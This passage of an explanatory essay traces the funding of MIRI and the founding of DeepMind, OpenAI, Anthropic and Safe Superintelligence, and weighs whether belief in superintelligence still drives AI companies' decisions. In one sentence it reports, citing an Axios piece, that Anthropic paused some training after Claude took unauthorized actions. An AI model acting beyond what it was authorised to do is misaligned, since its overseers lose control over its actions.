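| 2022–2024 | $1.5–1.9 million | Savings from earlier gifts | Safety research, then a campaign for a halt |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | $16.3 million in announced gifts | Moskovitz | Campaign for a halt |

The donations in the table's last row began with MIRI's first fundraiser in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker. This fell well short of the $6 million target, and MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices were partly to blame. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million.

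### What the donor lists leave out

The largest donors in MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, together with Thiel's foundation, are as follows. MIRI last updated the list on 30 April 2026.

| Donor | Total | Share of all the named donors' gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | about 40% |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | about 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | about 8% |
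| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | about 4% |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | about 4% |

The named donors together gave about $40 million. But MIRI's donor list includes only those who have given at least $5,000 and want recognition. It also omits the $10 million from Moskovitz, although MIRI had announced it. The anonymous investor of 2021 had also given about $1 million earlier, for a total of $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy gave. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* mentions three different unnamed Ethereum investors who have each given $500,000 or more.

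The totals include matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted, so the same dollar may appear under two names. Tallinn supplies much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, which is listed separately, so he has given more than the figure beside his name. If Moskovitz and Tuna supplied nearly all of Open Philanthropy's share apart from Delo's, the couple have given about $24 million, more than any other known donor.

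Thiel mattered more than his place on the list suggests. His foundation's total contribution would have funded MIRI for only three months in 2024, but the institute depended on him when few other rich people took it seriously.

### What the gifts paid for

MIRI reported revenue of $65.5 million from 2010 to 2024, and about 95% of it came in 2013 or later, after the institute had turned to mathematics. Figures for 2000 to 2009 are missing, but even if the institute had raised $500,000 in each of those years, which is probably too high, the share would still be 88%.

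The institute never gave a clear date for abandoning its plan to build a superintelligence. In 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that they were laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI, and that the project could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right theory and team. Its 2013 mission statement still allowed for such a project. By 2017 MIRI was receiving that much, with revenue of $5.9 million, but it spent only $2.1 million and continued with research. Outsiders cannot fully check what it did after 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its work. It hired the well-known programmer Edward Kmett that year, though he said his own research would remain open. Even if some of the unpublished work was meant to lead to a safer kind of AI, MIRI's budget was tiny compared with those of the AI companies.

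An organisation can also change its plans before it has spent a gift. From 2022 to 2024 MIRI received $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million, so earlier gifts paid for most of its change from research to campaigning. The anonymous donor of 2021 had spread the money over several years, allowing MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million a year until 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The donor had given to a research institute but was now funding a campaign for an international halt, and nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the donor approved. Moskovitz and the donors of 2025 more clearly supported the campaign, because they gave after MIRI had announced its new aim.

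About two-thirds of MIRI's spending in 2024 was on pay. Yudkowsky received $599,970, which is high for a charity of that size but much less than AI companies pay their leading researchers.

Much more of the money that helped to build powerful AI came from investments in companies, including some by Thiel and Tallinn, than from funding for the movement's organisations.

### Singularity University and the Future of Life Institute

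Singularity University, by contrast, drew money from corporate sponsors and students. According to The New York Times, Google had given it more than $250,000 by 2010, and its other corporate supporters included Autodesk, Nokia and Genentech. It rented its site from NASA. In the early years, students paid $25,000 for a ten-week course and executives paid $15,000 for nine days. Sponsors and students had ordinary reasons to pay, so their money is weak evidence that they believed in a singularity.

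Some of Singularity University's money may have paid for safety research. MIRI's filings for 2012 and 2013 show $698,130 from sales of assets, which probably includes what the university paid for the Singularity Summit and MIRI's old name.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, grew partly out of MIRI's ideas. Tallinn credits MIRI with shaping his views on AI safety. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that July it announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, mostly from Musk's money. The institute has also given MIRI $412,252.

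Buterin's gift to the same institute in 2021 was far larger. Longterm Wiki values it at $665.8 million, about ten times MIRI's total revenue for 2010 to 2024. Most of it was in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Its creators had sent Buterin half the total supply without asking him, which gave the currency publicity. Selling such a large holding usually pushes the price down, so the institute probably raised less than $665.8 million. Giving away these coins also cost Buterin much less than donating the same amount from his own savings, so the gift is weaker evidence of how strongly he felt about AI than the money he gave to MIRI.

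## Did believers in superintelligence found the leading AI companies?

Believers in superintelligence helped found DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The singularitarian movement was directly involved only in founding DeepMind, where one of the three founders came from its circles and the movement's main donor provided most of the initial funding. The movement's ideas reached the other companies indirectly, through DeepMind, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and effective altruists.

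### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg was the one with roots in the movement. According to TIME, he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer and decided there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this seriously enough to return to university in 2003. He had also worked for Goertzel, and his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute.

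In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance that human-level AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of being built at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He kept working on it, and in 2023 he told TIME that a capable and ethical machine could make the world much better. Legg is one of the clearest examples of a singularitarian in the industry, because he changed careers for the idea long before the field paid well.

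Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and in 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed him for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared one of its assumptions, that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined elite scientists working on it together in a secluded research centre. Suleyman was more interested in practical problems such as hospital pagers. Without Legg, Hassabis would probably still have started an AI company, though perhaps not one that announced AGI as its goal.

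Hassabis needed the movement to raise money. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit. Thiel was paying for the conference, and Hassabis wanted a minute with him. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, in the newsletter Millicosm, adds that Legg had introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit.

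The introduction is well documented but probably made little difference. He had planned the meeting for a year and was speaking at the other man's conference, so he could probably have found someone else to introduce him. The Summit would have been harder to replace, because few other events in 2010 brought together people who wanted to build AGI and a billionaire willing to pay for it.

DeepMind first raised £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from Thiel and his firm and £600,000 from others. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Thiel got half the company for about $2 million, a very low price, and that Hassabis had "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to invest. Mallaby slightly overstates the lack of other investors, but without the 70% from Thiel and his firm, DeepMind could easily have failed or been delayed by years.

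Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Some accounts also name him as one of its original backers, but Tallinn has corrected this, saying he took no part in the first round.

Hodson thinks Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did, and cites a 2009 talk in which Thiel said his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long. But two years earlier, Thiel had told Reason that he was not saying it would happen. According to the LessWrong review, he had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. A firm believer would have been glad that others were coming round, so Thiel looks more like an investor who enjoyed backing unpopular ideas.

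DeepMind then needed a richer owner. Facebook offered its founders more than Google did, but would not accept their conditions that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. They sold to Google in January 2014 for about $650 million. Hassabis had other reasons to prefer Google. It could provide enough computing power, and when he tested Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by praising augmented reality and 3D printing, he found him just as excited about those as about AI. Even so, turning down the larger offer is better evidence of the founders' concern about safety than anything they said. But the Millicosm review describes the oversight plan as a complete failure, with no committee left and Google selling military technology to the government.

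### OpenAI

Elon Musk learned to worry about AI partly from Hassabis. They met around 2012 at a conference that Thiel's investment fund organised, and later had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. He later tried to buy the company but lost to Google.

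Elon Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, then the head of Google, is the best-known story about OpenAI's origins. According to Metz and colleagues, the two men argued at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page described a digital utopia in which people would merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", and Musk later said this was "the last straw".

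If that date is right, the quarrel cannot have started OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public largely by Musk's lawsuit, shows that Sam Altman had proposed the project to Musk on 25 May and that Musk agreed to an outline on 24 June. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, before Musk tried to buy DeepMind, which would make it more plausible that the quarrel influenced OpenAI's founding.

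In his first email, Altman considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran. A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, decide how to use it when the right course was unclear.

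This is the argument from inevitability that Vinge made in 1993, applied to a particular competitor. The emails are more revealing than the founders' later interviews because neither man was writing for the public. But Altman had a reason to stress the danger of Google, since he was asking for help from someone who had just failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind.

Musk feared DeepMind for years. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Tech Emails Files, an archive of court exhibits, includes a message in which Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's other founders shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever concluded that Musk should not have that much power either. Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI in late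 2017 and left in February 2018.

Rivalry explains Elon Musk's conduct as well as fear does. He tried to buy DeepMind, helped to found OpenAI, tried to take it over and then started xAI. The two motives are hard to separate in someone who thinks the first builder of AGI will rule the world.

The evidence that Yudkowsky played a part in founding OpenAI is mainly a remark by Altman. Alton recalls in *The end is nigh*, an article in The Spectator, that Altman credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start it. Altman wrote this on Twitter in February 2023, in a post that also said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky was by then one of the best-known opponents of building AGI, so the compliment was partly a tease. His name does not appear in the 2015 emails between Altman and Musk.

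Altman's blog is better evidence of the movement's influence. In early 2015, a few months before he wrote to Musk, Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an essay on the dangers of AI. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. That makes influence likely, though "critical" may still be an exaggeration.

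The founding researchers' pay gives a rough idea of how much they would give up for the project. Some gave up a lot of money to join OpenAI, while others gave up none. OpenAI first offered them $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after the launch because DeepMind was making large counteroffers. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. DeepMind had offered another $250,000, less than he got at OpenAI. The founding team also received shares in Y Combinator's start-ups.

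Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding for OpenAI and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. Fortune (2024) reports that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

### Anthropic

Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models. According to Metz and colleagues, he thought a $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 was making the company too commercial. He and others tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about fifteen of them started Anthropic.

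Anthropic's founders had close ties to effective altruism. When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela Amodei, who became Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". These ties are stronger evidence that the founders were concerned about AI risk than that they wanted superintelligence.

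Anthropic's first investors came from the same circles. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was a prominent effective altruist, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Amodei's team could probably have raised money elsewhere. It had just built GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day, and Microsoft had shown that large companies would pay for such work. But ordinary investors might have wanted more control than FTX, which accepted non-voting shares.

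### Safe Superintelligence and its successors

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In September 2024, when the company had about ten employees and no product, it raised $1 billion from venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. In April 2025 it raised about $2 billion more, at a valuation of $32 billion, from investors including Google's parent company and Nvidia.

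Other start-ups have announced similar aims. Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former DeepMind researchers, said it was building superintelligent autonomous systems. It had raised $130 million by March 2025 and raised $2 billion that October, with Nvidia as a major investor. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on Go, has left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which has backing from Sequoia and reportedly raised about $1 billion.

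| Company | Early money | Largest early backer | Backer's link to the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | £2 million | Thiel, 70% | Funded Yudkowsky's institute |
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | About $135 million in gifts | Musk, up to a third | Had given to the Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic, 2021–2022 | $704 million | FTX, about 71% | Its head was an effective altruist |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024–2025 | About $3 billion | Venture capital firms | None needed |

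In 2010 a founder who wanted to build AGI had to find a wealthy, eccentric backer, but by 2024 ordinary venture capitalists were competing to invest. These investors did not have to believe in superintelligence, because a team of famous researchers is valuable to any large AI company. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and, when co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused, hired another co-founder, Daniel Gross.

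### What would have happened without them?

The technology came mostly from people outside the movement. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students trained a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Hinton thought at the time that Legg's forecast was crazy, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. The Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton and his students $12 million to join it, but Hinton held an auction instead. Google won with a bid of $44 million, beating Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, which dropped out early. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

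Google would therefore have had the researchers, the chips and the main ideas even if nobody had held a Singularity Summit. It would also have had Page, who believed in superintelligence. His father had worked on early neural networks, and Page had said that he built Google to found an AI company. Sutskever, one of the two students, trained under Hinton. Page and Sutskever would still have been involved in AI without the singularitarian movement, and Hassabis probably would have been too.

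Without OpenAI, a popular chatbot might have arrived a year or two later than ChatGPT did in November 2022. Google had already built language models by then but, unlike OpenAI, had not made them central to its plans. A delay of a decade is much less likely, because other companies were hiring from the same small group of researchers and could see the same results.

The believers probably had more influence on the stated goal of building AGI. Altman said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because of his plans. He may be overstating this, since in January of that year Google paid about $650 million for a company whose declared purpose was AGI, after both Facebook and Musk had tried to buy it. But most academics did avoid the subject, and a company without believers would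 have had little reason to put AGI in its mission statement.

Believers also wrote safety rules into their companies' founding documents. DeepMind's founders made oversight of AGI a condition of the sale to Google. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone at OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity. Facebook refused DeepMind's conditions, which suggests that an ordinary technology company would not have adopted such rules unprompted.

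Yudkowsky's own contribution is harder to estimate, because it depends on a chain of events. The argument that OpenAI would not exist without him assumes that Thiel would not have funded DeepMind without Yudkowsky and his institute's Summit, that DeepMind would have failed without Thiel, and that nobody would have founded OpenAI without DeepMind to fear. If each assumption has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Yudkowsky may also have influenced Altman directly, which would raise the figure. But Altman's claim that Yudkowsky accelerated AGI more than anyone else is hard to defend, given the contributions of Hinton and his students.

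### Did they speed up the race they feared?

Gregory, who reported on the subject for the podcast *The Last Invention*, argues in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI. Metz and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to the founders' belief that they alone could keep AI from endangering the world. Altman and Musk did not trust Google, Amodei did not trust Altman, and each time the distrust led to another competitor.

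Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint about Musk. He wrote on Twitter that AI researchers had been developing a spirit of cooperation, and that Musk destroyed it by launching OpenAI and shifting the focus to who would own the technology. Hassabis had also hoped to gather the best researchers in a single team. Defenders of the founders reply that AGI would still have come without DeepMind and OpenAI, perhaps from banks or from technology companies with no interest in the risks.

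Safety-minded funders face the charge more directly, because they paid for some of the race. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, roughly a fifth of all the donations the non-profit received. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to? (2023)* is a discussion among effective altruists about what such funding had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He pointed out that its purpose was to gain a seat on OpenAI's board and a relationship with the company, not to help it grow.

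Karnofsky took the seat. He has conceded that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is bad. But he does not think this is the only consideration, and he expects that another company in OpenAI's place would have cared less about the risks.

Whether the seat was worth $30 million depends partly on what happened in November 2023, two years after Karnofsky left the board. The board's members, including former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI for humanity's benefit. Investors and employees forced the board to take him back within five days. Through their board seats, people concerned about safety had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last.

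Tallinn has said that he invested in DeepMind partly to monitor it. That is a reasonable aim for a small shareholder in a company that will raise the money anyway. Leading a new company's first funding round, as he did at Anthropic, is harder to defend because it adds a competitor.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a race was inevitable. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, and notes that countries have cooperated to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. In the reviewer's reading of the book, Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China.

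The release of ChatGPT is the critics' best example. According to Mallaby, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI hurried its chatbot out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar one. Anthropic had built such a chatbot but was holding it back. Both companies had been founded out of concern about AI. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime".

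## Do these beliefs shape what AI companies decide now?

Believers helped found the leading AI companies, but those companies now take in billions of dollars and answer to investors, so other motives may now drive their decisions. Belief in superintelligence still explains some decisions about who should control AI. Profit and competition explain most of the spending, and several of the best-known decisions fit more than one motive.

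### Five explanations

| Main motive | What a company with this motive would do |
|---|---|
| Belief in superintelligence | Give up money to get there first or more safely, and make rules for what happens afterwards |
| Profit | Build what customers pay for, and drop promises that cost more than they bring in |
| Fear of competitors | Copy rivals' moves within months, even when the returns are doubtful |
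| National rivalry | Slow down only while China is safely behind |
| Attracting investors and staff | Make its largest claims when raising money or hiring, and change little else |

Belief is the hardest of these to test because it can push a company in opposite directions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close and dangerous may want to slow down, or may want to hurry if they also think their own company is the most careful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used illustrative numbers to explain the case for hurrying. If things would go well 80% of the time with your company in the lead and 60% of the time with any other, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. A company with no interest in superintelligence would also keep going, because it wants the revenue.

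Like statements, decisions are better evidence of belief when they cost something. Suppose a company goes ahead with something whenever

M + B > 0

Here M is the money the company expects to make (negative for a loss), and B is the dollar value its leaders place on the effect on superintelligence. If M is $1 billion, leaders go ahead whether they care a great deal about superintelligence or not at all. If M is minus $1 billion, they go ahead only if B is above $1 billion.

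The test has three weaknesses. A better reputation may make up for an apparent sacrifice. People other than the decision-makers may bear the loss. And a real sacrifice may have nothing to do with superintelligence. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk by refusing to let the US defence department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could have made the same decision.

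### OpenAI's charter and the AGI clause

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), follows this condition through seven years of announcements. It would have been an odd request from a purely commercial company, but it makes sense if OpenAI believed it might build AGI and Microsoft doubted it. For example, if the rights to AGI would be worth $1 trillion and OpenAI saw a 10% chance of building it under the contract,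 keeping those rights was worth $100 billion to OpenAI. If Microsoft put the chance at 0.01%, giving them up cost it only $100 million. The clause therefore suggests that OpenAI took AGI more seriously than Microsoft did, though it does not show that OpenAI gave anything up.

Later definitions of AGI moved away from the one in OpenAI's charter. Under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, which The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than whether machines outperform people, but profits also depend on things other than ability, such as advertising sales, and a machine more intelligent than any person would not qualify until it could make enough money. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would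 have to verify any claim to have reached AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lose its exclusive rights. The Decoder notes that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider. According to an article on index.vn, this removed a legal obstacle to OpenAI's deal with Amazon, worth up to $50 billion.

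OpenAI gave up a clause that could have released it from its payments, which would have been valuable if the company expected to reach AGI well before 2030. Altman had been saying for almost a year that superintelligence was close. He may have doubted that a panel would agree that OpenAI had reached AGI, or thought the cap was worth more than the clause. But a profit motive alone can explain the exchange, because OpenAI gained a large customer and supplier in return for a clause that might never have applied.

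OpenAI has not yet acted on its most demanding promise, which is to stop competing with a developer that is close to AGI and shares its values. By September 2026 some observers thought Anthropic was ahead, and a month later Altman told his staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. OpenAI can argue that Anthropic doesn't meet one of the conditions, and since OpenAI itself judges whether they are met, the promise doesn't constrain it unless it chooses to keep it.

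### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Helen Toner, one of the directors, answered that this could be consistent with its mission. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, a director who put the safe development of AGI ahead of the business might say that.

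The complaint against Altman was about honesty, however. Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board that removed him, said in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year beforehand. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the removal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. In May 2024, Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures.

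These accounts can be reconciled. Distrust was the immediate cause, and the directors' beliefs probably made them more willing to act on it. A chief executive who misleads the board is a problem at any company, but a much bigger one if the directors think the company is about to build the most powerful technology in history.

The directors who dismissed Altman put a great deal of money at risk, but little of it was their own. Toner and the other two outside directors owned no shares. Sutskever did have a financial interest in OpenAI, and three days after the dismissal he signed a letter asking for Altman's return and said he had never meant to harm the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter, threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

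Altman was back within five days. The employees' shares might have become worthless without him, which is enough to explain the letter. But many of them also admired him, and some thought OpenAI had the best chance of building AGI well and did not want it broken up. All three were reasons to sign, so the letter doesn't show which mattered most.

### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg announced the laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 30 June. Meta then offered individual researchers large pay packages. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much.

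A company that does not believe in a singularity could justify such an offer just to improve its advertising and chatbots. The researcher would cost about $63 million a year, while Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, much of it on data centres for AI. He would pay for himself if his ideas made that spending 0.1% more productive.

Fear of competitors explains the timing. Meta's Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, disappointed developers, and within three months Zuckerberg was hiring from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That September he said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. This reasoning requires little belief in superintelligence. If missing it would cost Meta $10 trillion, an extra $200 billion is worth spending if there is more than a 2% chance that the money makes the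 difference.

Meta's shares fell by 11% on 30 October 2025, the day after the company raised its spending forecasts. Zuckerberg could ignore the fall because he controls most of the shareholder votes. His willingness to do so suggests some sincere belief, though a founder who feared losing his business to a rival would do the same. A week earlier Meta had cut about 600 jobs in its new laboratory, so it was paying generously only for the few people it thought could change the outcome.

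### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and went public that June. Maréchal writes that a major part of its pitch to investors depends on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is about to arrive. AGI is less prominent in the company's US filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The summary at the front covers the company's mission, strengths and markets without using the term. The term appears much later, where the company argues that owning data centres and power supplies will matter most "as AI systems converge toward artificial general intelligence".

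SpaceX's figures fit Maréchal's reading better. The company told investors that it could sell into markets worth $28.5 trillion a year. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. SpaceX left out China and Russia, and the business applications figure is roughly a quarter of what all other countries produce in a year. It makes little sense unless AI takes over a large share of the work that people now do, so the estimate implicitly depends on something like AGI.

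Companies choose such estimates to impress, and SpaceX needed this one to support a high price. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that SpaceX was marketing itself as an AI investment. Its AI business had lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, while its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that the offering depended much more on hopes of growth and deference to Musk than on the existing business.

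Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies word a prospectus more carefully than executives speak. In January, Musk told the World Economic Forum that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. In the filing, SpaceX warned that its plans for AI and space rely on "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist". Both a company that talks about AGI mainly to attract investors and a sincere believer with good lawyers would make bold claims where the legal risk is low and cautious ones where they could be sued.

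SpaceX's choice of customers is better evidence of its motives. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic committed to paying it $15 billion a year for computing power, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI business. In 2016 Musk feared that a rival who built AGI first would rule the world. Anyone who still feared that would hesitate to rent computers to a leading contender. He may trust Anthropic more than he trusted DeepMind, but the deal is what one would expect from a company that wanted to make money from its data centres.

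SpaceX also backed its claims with its own money, investing $12.7 billion in AI in 2025, more than in rockets and satellites combined, and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. This spending could reflect either an ordinary business plan or a belief in AGI.

### Anthropic drops a promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing alone. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy provided for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

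Kaplan's reason was fear of competitors, and there is no need to doubt that he meant it. But the decision also helped Anthropic financially. It had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and it would be worth less if it might have to stop while its rivals carried on. The decision also fits the belief that Anthropic is the safest builder of superintelligence and so should stay in the race. A promise to pause even if rivals don't is valuable only if the company keeps it when doing so is expensive. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never had to stop training because of this promise before withdrawing it.

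### Anthropic delays a model

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown. Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

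The absence of an incident matters, because almost any company will stop work after an accident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Profit is enough to explain these pauses, because customers and regulators expect companies to respond to such failures, but it is a weaker explanation for a delay that no outsider had demanded.

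Outsiders had already questioned Anthropic's motives. It published a report on the dangers of self-improving AI on 4 June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) draws attention to the timing. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A company in the lead usually gains if everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom", and that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

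The November delay is a better test of that claim because Anthropic delayed alone. The cost is hard to estimate. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. It will keep selling its existing models, so it loses only the revenue the new one would have added. If the new model would have increased revenue by a fifth, the loss is about $1.5 billion. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 0.1% rise in its share price would more than offset that loss. The delay may also free chips to serve paying customers, but a rival could use those six weeks to win customers permanently.

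Some LessWrong readers wondered whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the next weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a fake pause. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. They could show whether the delay was real if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.

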